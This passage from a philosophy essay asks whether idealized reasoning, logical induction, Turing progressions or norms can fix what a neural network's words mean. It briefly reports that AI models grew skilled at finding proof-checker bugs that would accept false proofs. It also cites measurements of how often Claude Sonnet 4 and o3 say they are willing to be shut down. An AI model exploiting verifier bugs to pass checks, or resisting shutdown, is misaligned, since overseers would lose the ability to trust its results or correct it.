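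The checker must be correct, especially when the search is unlimited. If a bug lets the checker accept a proof of 0 = 1, a long enough search may find a text that exploits it. Lean has had bugs like this. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding them in 2026, though he had not seen an agent exploit one unless asked to. He responded by writing a checker that comes with a proof of its correctness.

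The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that several independent checkers accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved, assuming set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof. This is as much assurance as anyone could reasonably want. It comes from the checkers' rules and the axioms of set theory, which mathematicians chose because they judged them to be good principles of reasoning. Whether they are good principles doesn't depend on the network's weights.

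A checker can make the weights almost irrelevant. If the decoding rule draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, a typical network gives every possible text some chance of appearing. Given unlimited attempts, it will therefore eventually write every valid proof, as would a program that typed at random. The strongest and weakest models would reach the same theorems, although the weakest might need longer than the age of the universe.

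A reasoning procedure that has the same endpoint for all networks suits mathematics, because a theorem has the same epistemic intension for every thinker who can express it. But the epistemic intensions of words such as "water" and "fruit" are supposed to depend on a network's weights. We can't use such a procedure to discover that one network uses "fruit" as cooks do and another as botanists do.

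We also need to translate the network's sentences before we can check them. The Lean and Mathlib communities had to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched the standard Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had examined carefully. When a network writes in its own words, someone has to decide which formal statement each sentence corresponds to. If the network writes "68 + 57 = 125", a checker can confirm the sum only after we translate "+" as addition. Kripke's sceptic would ask why we didn't translate it as quus. If a procedure for defining the content of the network's sentences includes this translation among its settings, it presupposes that content.

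No checker exists for most of the conditionals behind epistemic intensions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". We can definitely test a proof, but a similar test for "if D, then there is water in the pool" would require axioms for what counts as water. A programmer could write them, but they would express the programmer's view of what the network means.

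### Procedures that end in different places

Moral philosophers have a similar problem with values. On one popular view, a person should value whatever an idealized version of them would value. The idealization might involve learning all the relevant facts, thinking for a very long time, or debating with many copies of oneself. Critics argue that these procedures may lead to different values. Even a single procedure might do so, if the person's final values depend on which of two persuasive books they read first.

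We then need a reason to trust one endpoint over the others. We can't choose the procedure that best tracks the truth about what the person should value, because on this view the procedure determines that truth. We could choose it based on the person's present attitudes, but these may conflict, and the person could then never be mistaken about which procedure to use. Asking whether the idealized person would approve of the procedure is circular. That test is also too easy to pass, since a victim of brainwashing may sincerely approve of the process that changed their mind. Whatever procedure we pick, we can imagine a longer one with more checks that might have exposed a mistake in it.

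Gema and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether it was willing to be turned off. It gave a willing answer 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% of the time with the most. For o3, the figure rose slightly with more reasoning, from 72% to 76%. Sonnet 4's longer answers contained more reflection, but this alone doesn't make them a better guide to what the model values, if it values anything.

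The argument is much weaker for arithmetic than for values. If one procedure leads a network to 125 and another leads it to 5, a proof shows which procedure went wrong. Mathematics has an independent standard of correctness, which the view about values does without. We can therefore treat the procedures as fallible ways of finding the answer and choose between them by their results. But then we no longer *define* good reasoning as whatever the procedure produces, because the proof is what justifies the answer.

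The argument carries over much better to the application of concepts. Suppose one long run begins with plant reproduction and concludes that a tomato is a fruit, while another begins with recipes and concludes that it isn't. We can't settle this with a proof, because the runs differ on what "fruit" applies to. We also can't check which run is faithful to the network's concept, because we were supposed to use the procedure to find out what that concept is.

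Chalmers could reply that the network's word is indeterminate in this case. If equally good reasoning can lead to either verdict, neither conditional is a priori. This is a sensible treatment of "fruit", and it lets us count disagreement between procedures as evidence of indeterminacy. But not every disagreement is evidence of this. A network that abandons 38 because a user's teacher says 28 has also reached a different verdict by a different procedure, and that shouldn't make "19 + 19 = 38" indeterminate. We have to exclude the bad procedures first, which requires a standard for telling good reasoning from bad.

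One could instead hope that most reasonable procedures agree. Defenders of idealized values sometimes argue that people's idealized selves might differ over many things, but hardly any would devote their lives to eating bricks. For networks, we can partly test this by varying the prompt, the decoding rule and the reasoning budget. If a capable network's answer is that water is XYZ in our scenario under nearly all of these settings, the choice of setting matters very little for that answer.

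Agreement of this kind would make the stipulated choices much less arbitrary. It would still not distinguish errors from competence, because a network that never carries could settle on 28 for "19 + 19" under all of these settings.

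## Can ideal reasoning be defined mathematically as a limit?

A network may settle on a wrong answer however long it reasons. We could instead specify what a good series of reasoners must be like and ask what the series approaches. Chalmers suspects in *Insulated Idealization and the Problem of Self-Doubt* that there may be only such a series, with no perfect reasoner at the end. The series could still have a limit, just as ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on approach 1 without reaching it, but it might also have none, like 1, 2, 3 and so on. To define ideal reasoning this way, we need to show that the reasoners' verdicts converge, and that every good series converges to the same verdicts.

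### How logical induction works

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) precisely defines such a series. The paper deals with uncertainty that we could remove just by thinking, such as whether the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this kind of uncertainty. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows logically from anything, including 1 + 1 = 2, so anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must be equally certain about the digit. That rule suits an ideal reasoner but not one who is still improving.

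Their alternative treats probabilities as prices in a market:

1. A *deductive process* lists more and more theorems. On day *n*, for example, it might have listed everything that has a proof of at most *n* characters in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers.
2. Each day, a program sets a price between $0 and $1 for a share in every sentence. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents represents a probability of 70%.
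3. *Traders* are programs that buy and sell shares at these prices. A trader must work out its orders for day *n* in polynomial time, measured in *n*.
4. A trader *exploits* the prices if there is a limit to how much it could lose but no limit to how much it could gain. To calculate these amounts, we consider every way of assigning truth values that is still consistent with the theorems listed so far.
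5. A *logical inductor* is a series of prices that no trader exploits.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share every day. If the deductive process lists the sentence on day 10, the most the trader could have lost is the $4.50 it spent in the first nine days. By day 100 it has spent $50 on shares worth $100, and its profit keeps growing by 50 cents a day. These prices therefore don't form a logical inductor.

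Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Their algorithm simulates a growing pool of traders, gives each a budget, and searches for prices at which the pool as a whole can't make a significant profit. Such prices always exist because the traders' orders must change smoothly as prices change. If a trader could switch suddenly from buying to selling, there might be no price at which it did neither.

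### What happens to the prices in the limit

The price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy low, sell high and gain at least 20 cents each time, without limit. The value that the price approaches depends on the kind of sentence:

- If the axioms prove the sentence, its price approaches $1.
- If the axioms refute the sentence, its price approaches $0.
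- If the axioms do neither, the sentence is *undecidable* from them, and its price approaches a value strictly between $0 and $1.

The proof of the last result uses a trader that starts with $1. It buys a share when the price falls below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on, so it never spends more than its dollar. If the price approached zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares, and each might still be worth $1 because the axioms never refute the sentence. A similar argument with selling shows that the price can't approach $1.

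This suggests a definition of ideal verdicts on which a sentence is true if its price approaches $1, false if it approaches $0, and indeterminate otherwise. Errors along the way don't change these verdicts. Garrabrant and colleagues show that we could ruin all of an inductor's prices on day 23 and it would still be a logical inductor, with the same limit. This suits a theory on which a speaker's slips don't change what the speaker means.

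The researchers recognise that a much cruder method has the same limit for provable and refutable sentences. It prices every sentence at $0 until the deductive process lists it, then at $1. Logical inductors are better mainly because they use patterns to set prices before the proofs arrive. For instance, while a late digit of π is too hard to calculate, an inductor comes to price "this digit is a 7" at about 10 cents. Their limiting prices for undecidable sentences also obey the laws of probability, whereas the crude method prices both an undecidable sentence and its negation at $0. But an epistemic intension depends only on the final verdict, so for provable sentences the market provides nothing beyond the list of theorems.

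### The verdicts depend on the axioms

Whoever supplies the axioms therefore determines an inductor's verdicts on theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm receives only a stream of reports such as "#92305 or #19666 is true" and "#8517 is false", where the numbers stand for sentences. *What are universal inductors again* explains that we can use the same inductor for PA, set theory or another theory just by conditioning its probabilities on that theory's theorems.

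If we gave an inductor axioms on which "+" follows Kripke's rule for quus, its price for "68 + 57 = 5" would approach $1. So we have to decide whether a network's "+" means addition or quus before we can use an inductor, just as we do with a proof checker.

We can also use conditioning to supply a scenario, by adding the sentences of its canonical description one by one as extra axioms. There can be infinitely many sentences as long as an efficient program can list them, though some scenarios are too irregular for any program to list. As we add these axioms, the price of "there is H₂O in the pool" may approach $1. But the price of "there is *water* in the pool" will approach $1 only if the axioms also connect water with the things in the description.

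For undecidable sentences, the problem is that two inductors with the same axioms can disagree. We can even choose the limit of a sentence's price in advance. Suppose we add a trader with no budget limit to the pool, and it buys shares in an undecidable sentence when the price is below 20 cents and sells them when the price is above 20 cents. If the price stayed below 20 cents, the trader would keep buying shares that might all turn out to be worth $1, so the pool would stand to make unlimited gains. The algorithm prevents these gains, and the corresponding gains if the price stayed above 20 cents, so the price has to approach 20 cents. A trader that used 90 cents instead would produce another logical inductor that satisfies the definition equally well.

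Calling all undecidable sentences indeterminate would hide this disagreement, but it would also discard some preferences that ideal reasoning may need. For example, deRosset argued that we can dismiss a hidden caloric fluid only by preferring simple explanations. Logical inductors mildly favor simple sentences, because short programs can produce them and their prices must stay further from $0 if the axioms don't refute them. However, this never raises the price of an undecidable sentence to $1, and epistemic intensions require conclusive justification.

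### Truths that no program can list

Choosing better axioms can't eliminate undecidable sentences. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if a consistent theory includes PA and a program can list its axioms, the theory can't prove its own consistency. So an inductor based on PA prices "PA is consistent" strictly between $0 and $1 in the limit. An inductor based on standard set theory prices that sentence at $1 in the limit, but leaves the consistency of set theory undecided.

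Calling "PA is consistent" indeterminate would be implausible. It means that no finite text is a proof of a contradiction from Peano's axioms, and we can check whether any given text is such a proof. Most mathematicians also have a good argument that PA is consistent: the axioms are true of the whole numbers, and truths can't contradict one another. *Constructing the World* accordingly distinguishes between what we can prove from Peano's axioms and what we can know a priori.

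Turing's work on the halting problem shows that the difficulty extends beyond consistency. Suppose a program could list every truth of arithmetic. To find out whether a given program ever halts, we could wait until the list contained either "it halts" or "it never halts", since arithmetic can express both. Turing proved that no program can correctly determine in every case whether a program halts, so no program can list all the truths of arithmetic.

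A reasoner that can revise its answers does a little better. For example, a program can answer "never halts" about every program until it detects that program halting. It changes each answer at most once, and its final answers are all correct. The same method gives the right final answer on the consistency of PA. But at every stage, an answer that something never happens rests on a default assumption and a finite number of checks, so it is never conclusively justified.

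Even this method fails for more complicated questions, such as whether a program halts on *every* input. No computable procedure eventually gets all of these right, even if it can revise each answer any finite number of times. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a related result about probabilities. We might want a reasoner that checks more and more numbers to become certain that all numbers have a property. No computable sequence of probabilities can do this for every such claim and also be logically consistent in the limit.

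This affects the proposal to give a network larger and larger reasoning budgets until its verdict settles. Once we have fixed the settings, including a computable way to extend the context window, we can in principle calculate the network's verdict at each budget. The procedure is therefore computable and revises its verdicts, so for any weights, however well trained, it must fail to settle on the right answer to some questions of arithmetic.

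### Turing's progressions of theories

Each theory's gap also suggests how to extend it. Anyone who accepts PA should presumably accept that PA is consistent. As *Truth and Turing* asks, who would work in PA if they thought otherwise? In 1939, Turing studied what happens when we keep adding statements of this kind:

- PA₀ is PA.
- PA₁ is PA₀ plus the statement that PA₀ is consistent.
- PA₂ is PA₁ plus the statement that PA₁ is consistent, and so on.
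- PA_ω combines all of these theories, where ω marks the first position after all the finite ones.
- PA_ω₊₁ is PA_ω plus the statement that PA_ω is consistent.

This looks like Chalmers's series of better and better reasoners, and we can continue it far beyond ω + 1. Turing proved that for each true sentence saying that all whole numbers have some property, where we can check each number by calculation, some version of PA_ω₊₁ proves the sentence.

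There are different versions because we have to describe PA_ω before we can state that it is consistent. PA_ω has infinitely many axioms, so we describe it with a program that prints them, and many programs print the same axioms. *Ordinal Logics and Gödel Sentences* explains that the choice of program first matters at ω + 1, where it can change what the new theory proves.

We can see how this works with Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose we describe PA_ω with the following program:

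1. Start with the even number 4 and the theory PA₀.
2. If the even number is the sum of two primes, print the axioms that the current theory adds. Then repeat this step with the next even number and the next theory.
3. If it isn't, print "0 = 1" as an axiom.

(PA has infinitely many axioms, so a real program would have to print them in alternation with the rest.) If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program never reaches step 3, and it prints exactly the axioms of PA_ω. We now add the statement "the theory that this program prints is consistent". The resulting theory proves Goldbach's conjecture in a few lines. If the conjecture were false, the program would print "0 = 1" and the printed theory would be inconsistent, which contradicts the statement we added.

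Turing's construction is slightly more complicated, because his rules for building theories don't let us insert "0 = 1" directly. Instead, a counterexample would make the program include the theory that asserts its consistency. By Gödel's theorem, the result would again be inconsistent.

The proof gives us no evidence about whether Goldbach's conjecture is true. The same method would "prove" the false claim that every odd number greater than 1 is prime. The program would print "0 = 1" when it got to 9, and the theory with an axiom stating that this list is consistent would then "prove" the claim. To trust the proof of Goldbach's conjecture, we need to know that the program really prints the axioms of PA_ω, and we can know that only if we already know that the conjecture is true. *Truth and Turing* calls the apparent insight into mathematical knowledge "illusory" for this reason.

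### Feferman's theorem and the choice of path

Turing conjectured that a similar method would reach every truth of arithmetic. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) describes how Solomon Feferman refuted the conjecture in 1962 for the principle Turing had in mind, then proved it for a stronger one. Feferman's version adds a statement of the theory's soundness at each step: for every number *x*, if the theory proves that *x* has a certain property, then *x* has that property. For every true sentence of arithmetic, adding these statements along some path eventually yields a proof.

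The paths contain the information we were looking for, just as the program for Goldbach's conjecture did. For example, in one of the new proofs, Pakhomov and colleagues take any arithmetical sentence and construct an ordering of numbers that is *well-founded* (has no infinite descending sequence) exactly when the sentence is true. They use this ordering as the path. Adding soundness statements along it yields an induction principle for the ordering, and this principle implies the sentence. But we have no reason to trust the theories along the path unless the ordering is well-founded, so to justify using the path we must first establish that the ordering is well-founded, which is equivalent to the sentence.

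The paths don't need to be very long. For a true sentence of the form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that for every *z*...", Pakhomov and colleagues show that an ordering of length ω + 1 is enough. More alternations of "for every" and "there is" can require longer orderings, but what a path can prove depends largely on how we describe the ordering, rather than on its length.

We can't avoid the choice by finding one path that settles every question. If a program could generate such a path, it could also list all the truths of arithmetic, which Gödel's and Turing's results rule out. Feferman showed that complete paths exist if we don't require a program to generate them, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) explains that identifying one of these paths is harder than identifying the truths of arithmetic.

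Another response is to allow only natural descriptions, which would exclude the program that looks for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture. This is reasonable, and Pakhomov and colleagues note that the length of a natural path measures a theory's strength. But Feferman (1998), in *Ordinal logics*, says that the choice of representation is crucial and that Turing's approach becomes problematic without a clear rationale for that choice. Later researchers required the reasoner to recognise that a description is good before using it. If the reasoner must do this by proving it in an earlier theory, Turing's trick no longer works. But a program could then list everything the whole progression proves, so the progression, if sound, leaves out some truths.

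### Infinitely long proofs

Chalmers's simpler answer is that ideal reasoning may be infinitary. A sentence can be a priori for someone because it has an infinitely long proof, even though no mortal could finish it.

An infinitary reasoner can prove that all numbers have a property by checking 0, 1, 2 and so on, then drawing the general conclusion from all the results together. Logicians call this inference the *ω-rule*. With it, the reasoner can settle every sentence of arithmetic. Sentences such as "2 + 3 = 5" can be settled by calculation. A true "there is" sentence follows from an example, and a true "for every" sentence follows from its infinitely many instances, each simpler than the sentence itself. For instance, "PA is consistent" follows from checking every finite text and finding that none is a proof of a contradiction.

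We have reason to accept this answer apart from Gödel's theorems. If a scenario contains infinitely many stars, a reasoner may have to check all of them to conclude that every star has a planet, even if the mathematics is easy. The ω-rule also doesn't require us to pick a path for each sentence, and it is hard to see how it could lead from truths to a falsehood. For arithmetic, infinitary reasoning therefore seems a much better ideal than any computable limit.

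The ω-rule covers claims about the whole numbers, but claims about all sets can't be reduced to a list of cases that we check by calculation. Adopting the rule also depends on our judgment that it is valid. A finite reasoner can check more and more cases, but however many it checks, the checks alone don't justify a conclusion about all of them. We add the rule that allows that conclusion when we define the limit.

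### What ties the limit to one network?

The ω-rule would lead all networks to the same truths of arithmetic, provided their symbols have the same meanings. But if a network's "+" stands for windowed addition, infinitary reasoning will establish the truths about windowed addition just as reliably. The definition of the limit must therefore use something about the network to determine which function "+" stands for.

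We could start the series with the network's verdicts. A network with a finite context window can respond to only finitely many prompts, so we could use its answers as the prices for the first million days and let a logical inductor take over afterwards. By the result about day 23, the whole series would still be a logical inductor. But for the same reason, the network's answers would not affect the limit. A network that never carries when adding and a network that always adds correctly would end up with identical verdicts.

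We could instead take the axioms from the network, by letting the deductive process list the sentences that the network confidently accepts and everything that follows from them. But if the network accepts "19 + 19 = 28" along with sentences that imply that the sum is 38, the list will eventually contain a contradiction. No assignment of truth values is then consistent with the list, so there are no further gains for a trader to make. No trader can exploit any series of prices, so every series counts as a logical inductor. To prevent this, we would have to remove the network's errors from the list first, but we wanted to use the limit to identify those errors.

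A third option is to use the network's answers only for undecidable sentences, by adding a trader with no budget limit. If no axiom settles whether tomatoes are fruit, we could program the trader to hold the price of "there is fruit in the bowl" at 40 cents, to match the network's immediate answers in the tomato example, or at 80 cents, to match its considered ones. The limit would then depend on the network only because we had copied one of its dispositions into the market, and we would still have to choose which one to copy.

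The table shows what each kind of limit can settle, and what we have to supply first.

| Kind of limit | What it can settle | What we must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Prices in a logical inductor | Everything that the axioms prove or refute | The axioms |
| Verdicts that a program can revise | Some further truths, such as which programs never halt, but not all of arithmetic | A default verdict for each question |
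| Theories extended along a path | Any given truth of arithmetic | A suitable path, which can be as hard to recognise as the truth itself |
| Infinitely long proofs | All of arithmetic | The ω-rule and the meanings of the arithmetical symbols |

We would also have to supply principles for when words such as "water" and "fruit" apply. In the tomato scenario, the price of "there is fruit in the bowl" approaches $1 if we supply a botanist's principle for "fruit" and $0 if we supply a cook's. Both series of prices satisfy the definition of a logical inductor, so the definition gives us no reason to prefer either principle as an account of what the network means.

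## Where would the norms of ideal reasoning for a network come from?

We need *norms*, standards for telling good inferences from bad ones, to prefer the cook's principle for "fruit" to the botanist's, or carrying to not carrying. These norms might hold for every possible thinker. Or they might come from the best overall interpretation of the network, from what its training rewarded, or from the network's own judgements about its inferences. We can apply our four tests to each source by checking whether it fixes a verdict for every scenario, separates errors from competence, avoids presupposing the content it defines, and avoids relying on external facts.

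### Norms that hold for any thinker

*Inferentialism* is the view that a concept gets its content from its role in reasoning. For example, a symbol means "and" if a thinker uses it to join A and B into one claim and infers each of them from that claim. In *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, Chalmers defends a two-tier version. Most ordinary concepts, such as knowledge and water, are in the upper tier and get their content from inferences that connect them to basic concepts in the lower tier. These basic concepts may include number, consciousness, space, time, colour, "ought" and "I".

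Inferences only connect thoughts to other thoughts, so the basic concepts need another source of content. Chalmers suggests that some get it from *acquaintance*, direct awareness of something, such as a colour one is seeing. Others, such as the concepts of logic and mathematics, may get it from very general patterns of inference, as "and" does.

Epistemic intensions could be defined by the inferences a thinker *should* make or by those it is *disposed* to make. Chalmers takes the first option and asks whether someone who supposes D, a canonical description of a scenario, should ideally conclude S. One objection is that nobody can take in a whole canonical description, and it seems odd to say that people ought to do what they can't. Chalmers replies that some "oughts" are idealized, and that the word matters little as long as there are definite facts about what is a priori.

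Chalmers also argues that simple rules could determine most of an intension. Chalmers, in *Two-Dimensionalism and Inferentialism*, a set of slides, gives a list for "knowledge" that runs roughly as follows:

1. If a claim is false, nobody knows it.
2. If someone doesn't believe a claim, they don't know it.
3. If someone's belief is justified, they *provisionally* count as knowing it.
4. If the belief rests on a falsehood, they don't know it.
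5. If the belief is true by luck, they *provisionally* count as not knowing it.

We apply the rules in order until a firm rule settles the case. If none does, the last provisional verdict stands. If there is no provisional verdict, the case is indeterminate. Smith's belief about Jones and Brown is justified, so rule 3 provisionally counts it as knowledge. But it rests on the falsehood that Jones owns a Ford, so rule 4 settles that Smith lacks knowledge.

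This is useful for networks because each rule fits easily in a prompt, so we would need heavy idealization only for the hardest cases. But if a network treats rule 3 as firm and concludes that Smith knows, it may be reasoning badly with our concept of knowledge or reasoning well with a different one. The list doesn't settle which, because it describes only our concept.

Chalmers considers a version of this problem the most important objection to basing content on norms. What a thinker should infer seems to depend on what their words mean. Someone who means addition by "+" should answer 125 to 68 + 57, and someone who means quus should answer 5. If meaning explains the norm, the norm can't also explain meaning, so the proposal fails our third test. Chalmers largely concedes this and turns to dispositions.

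The resulting proposal is to collect the a priori inferences that a thinker is disposed to make with a concept, and assign the concept an intension on which those inferences preserve truth at every scenario. A disposition to infer "untidy" from "bachelor" doesn't count, because that inference isn't a priori. But whether an inference is a priori also seems to depend on content, so Chalmers looks for psychological signs that an inference is a priori. Perhaps the thinker finds the inference compelling without relying on any other premise, or would never give it up, or has a distinctive feeling when making it.

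We can't use the last sign for a network without experiences. We could look for the other two, but they would misclassify some errors. A network that never carries might go from "9 + 9" to "write 8 and move on" without relying on any other premise, and might never retract that step. By both signs, this mistake would count as part of what the network means by "+". Chalmers accepts that the signs are imperfect and describes the search for better ones as an open research programme.

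He is more confident about Kripke's sceptic. We can define addition using *successor*, the function that takes each whole number to the next one:

- *x* + 0 = *x*.
- *x* + (the successor of *y*) = the successor of (*x* + *y*).

A network that accepts both rules could therefore mean addition even if it can't do 341-digit sums. But this assumes that its phrase "the next number" already means successor, not a function that stops at the largest number the network can name. Chalmers puts successor in the lower tier, where it would get its content from acquaintance or from general patterns of inference. He suspects that acquaintance depends on consciousness, which a network may lack. The patterns of inference in a finite network would also fit the bounded function, so we need something else to rule that function out.

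### Natural properties as magnets

David Lewis proposed that words tend to refer to *natural* properties, which are fundamental or easy to define in fundamental terms. For example, "gold" refers to a chemical element, not to the mixed category of gold and fool's gold. Philosophers call such properties *reference magnets*. Addition is simpler than quus, so "+" might refer to addition even when a thinker's dispositions fit both.

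Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, argues that naturalness can't override the judgements of informed, reflective speakers. If it could, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders. Speakers who learned the facts about fool's gold decided that it wasn't gold, so naturalness had its effect through their judgements. Chalmers allows naturalness a further role where a thinker's dispositions are irrational or run out, but he suggests that norms could play this role instead. Someone disposed to answer "5" when asked for 65 + 78 may still mean addition by "+", because they are not judging as they should.

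Naturalness gives a good answer to the sceptic's question about very large numbers. The network has no dispositions about numbers it can't name, so no output it would produce conflicts with choosing addition over windowed addition.

Naturalness is less helpful when the network does have dispositions. Addition is more natural than addition without carrying, so we might say that a network that never carries means addition and makes mistakes. But the botanist's category of fruit is presumably more natural than the cook's, so the same reasoning would imply that a cook's network is wrong whenever it denies that a tomato is fruit. Chalmers can avoid this by treating the cook's verdicts as reflective and the bad sums as irrational. We can't use naturalness to draw that distinction, because it counts against the network in both cases.

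Naturalness could also make a network's content depend on facts outside the network. If naturalness means closeness to the fundamental physics of the surrounding world, duplicate networks in worlds with different physics could refer to different things. This is less of a worry for addition, because its simplicity doesn't depend on physics.

In his slides, Chalmers lists four options for what the norms could be based on: the thinker's actual inferences, a naturalistic theory of rationality, conscious experience, or nothing further. If the norms have no further basis and hold necessarily, duplicates share them, but nobody could derive them from the weights.

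### Norms applied by an interpreter

An *interpretivist* starts with the whole system and asks which beliefs, desires and meanings would make the most sense of it. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, recalls Lewis's 1974 version of the problem, in which we are supposed to know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, but nothing about his mind or language, and have to "solve for the rest". The interpreter is only a device and not an external fact, because Karl's beliefs are those that the *best* interpretation assigns to him, whether or not anybody works it out.

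Norms of rationality help determine which interpretation is best. In a simple version of this view, people have the beliefs and desires that make their actions reasonable, meaning that their actions would tend to satisfy their desires if their beliefs were true. The interpreter can also use everything else a network would say, so an isolated slip such as answering 28 to "19 + 19" can still count as a mistake. But if the network never carries in any context, the most charitable interpretation is that it uses "+" to mean addition without carrying. All its sums are then correct, so the interpreter no longer counts as errors the answers we wanted to identify as errors.

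Too many interpretations can also be equally good. Suppose we reinterpret a network's words as follows:

- "Paris" refers to Canberra, and "Canberra" refers to Paris.
- Every other name keeps its usual reference.
- "Is in France" applies to Canberra and to everything in France except Paris.

"Paris is in France" is still true under the new interpretation, because "Paris" refers to Canberra and "is in France" applies to Canberra. If we reinterpret all the other predicates in the same way, every sentence keeps its truth value and every valid argument stays valid, so the interpreter can't choose between the two interpretations by looking for true beliefs or valid reasoning.

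Robbie Williams tries to solve this problem in *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, describes three additions that Williams makes to traditional interpretivism. First, Williams explains the content of states of perception and action separately, using Karen Neander's teleological theory. Second, his interpreter assigns content to word-like symbols in the mind as well as to whole states. Third, he counts good induction, inference to the best explanation and even morality as part of rationality, along with coherence.

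Williams thinks he needs the broader notion of rationality because perception and action concern only a limited "bubble" around the thinker. Without that notion, we could still rearrange the contents of thoughts about everything outside the bubble. Chalmers thinks the broader notion is unnecessary. If perception gives somebody the concept of being one metre apart, they can combine such distances to think about an object 200 metres away, far outside the bubble.

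Chalmers also doubts that induction and morality help to fix content. We can easily imagine an agent with no morals, and only slightly less easily one who never learns from experience. An agent who rejects even simple deductions, such as inferring B from A and "if A, then B", is much harder to imagine. Chalmers would therefore choose contents mainly to make key inferences valid rather than to make the agent rational. Validity is easier to define than rationality, and Williams needs a non-normative account of what makes beliefs rational, which may not exist.

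The argument about agents seems persuasive, but it doesn't give us norms for *ideal* reasoning. Chalmers may need a preference for simple explanations to dismiss deRosset's hidden caloric fluid. An interpreter who looks only for valid inferences would have no reason to call the opposite preference a mistake.

Chalmers's solution to the bubble problem is also hard to apply to networks that take only text, because they receive tokens and get no visual input from two objects a metre apart. It may be easier to apply to networks that also process images. But Neander's theory assigns content to perceptual states based on their history, so an interpreter who uses it relies on external facts.

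### Propositional interpretability and its critics

In his 2025 paper, Chalmers adapts Lewis's problem to AI. The task is to work out a system's *propositional attitudes*, such as its beliefs and goals, from computational facts about the system and relevant facts about its environment. He proposes building a "thought logger" that would record these attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgement with credence 0.8 that a certain move would win, and then the goal of making that move.

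Chalmers counts a neural network's history among the computational facts, along with its weights, architecture, activations, inputs and outputs, so the attitudes in the log could differ between duplicates with different histories. He notes that we could instead log only narrow content, for example by writing "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water". This would suit epistemic intensions, but we would still need a theory of how the weights determine the narrow content.

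Chalmers says that nobody has anything close to a complete theory of this kind. Most existing theories rely on two principles. According to the *information* principle, an internal state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions, which may be those of training. According to the *use* principle, it represents whatever the processing and behaviour it causes are directed at. Chalmers thinks the information principle works well for perception, while the use principle works better for abstract concepts but often leaves content indeterminate. This is a difficulty for narrow content, because the use principle depends more on the network itself but leaves more undecided.

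Even a complete theory might not let us calculate every attitude. Chalmers points out that if an attitude depended on whether some process in the system ever halts, no general method could identify it in every case. The network could then determine a verdict that nobody could derive from its weights.

The conference abstract *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026) objects that there may be no unique sequence of thoughts for the logger to find. It argues that incompatible sets of beliefs and desires may satisfy every constraint on interpretation equally well, even if one constraint is ideal rationality. The log would then depend on the interpreter's prior choices. According to the abstract, we must either abandon interpretivism or find and justify stricter constraints.

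This is a serious objection to using rationality alone, as the Paris and Canberra example shows. It is weaker against a two-tier theory, because if something else fixes what some of the network's words refer to, we can't swap the two cities. But it is in doubt whether a text-only network has any such words. Calling all the disputed content indeterminate wouldn't help much either, since it would leave very few definite verdicts.

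### Norms from training

Training offers a standard of error that doesn't depend on how charitably we interpret the network. *Teleosemantic* theories explain a representation's content by its function, and its function by its history, as Warren explains normal functioning by history. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains how learning can give a system's representations a function. The representations are accurate when they fulfil that function and misrepresent things when they don't.

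*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) discusses a view on which behaviour succeeds if its outcome is of a kind that helped create or reinforce the disposition behind it. Suppose a network's training rewarded correct sums, but the network never learned to carry, so it always answers 28 to "19 + 19" and would never withdraw that answer. On this view the answer is still a failure, although none of the network's dispositions could show that it is.

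But training doesn't always reward truth. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, suggest that the function of a configuration of weights depends on its role in reducing the network's error during training. In the first stage of training, error means failing to predict the next token. If most of the training text gave 19 + 19 as 28, weights that predicted "28" would fulfil their function.

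*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction. It argues that the internal states of a model trained only to predict text aren't beliefs, even if they represent the world. Falsity alone makes a belief defective, but a representation that helps such a model predict text is doing what it is supposed to do even if it is false. If developers then train the model to be truthful, truth can become part of the standard for its internal states, and those states can become beliefs.

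Human raters often provide this later training by scoring the model's answers. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the raters reward what they *believe* to be true, so the link to truth may be too indirect. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, goes further and argues that a language model is connected with the world only through its raters. If all the raters were cooks who considered tomatoes vegetables, and the network called tomatoes fruit, it would be unclear whether the network or its raters were wrong.

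Training also covers only finitely many cases. The sums rewarded in training fit windowed addition as well as they fit addition, so the sceptic can ask which function training selected for. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), which defends a teleosemantic approach to AI, reports the general worry that behaviour and evolutionary history don't give representations determinate content.

The proposal clearly fails the fourth test. Hofweber and colleagues say it matters whether developers chose the training text *because* it was true or it merely happened to be true. Suppose two companies train the same architecture on the same text in the same order and end up with identical weights, but one chose the text for its accuracy and the other because it was cheap. On this view, the first network might have beliefs while the second has none.

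The Swampman thought experiment has the same structure. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* describes a molecular duplicate of the philosopher Donald Davidson that forms in a swamp after a lightning strike. Swampman would talk just as Davidson did but has no history of evolution or learning, so teleosemantics seems to imply that his mental states have no content. Many philosophers find this wildly implausible.

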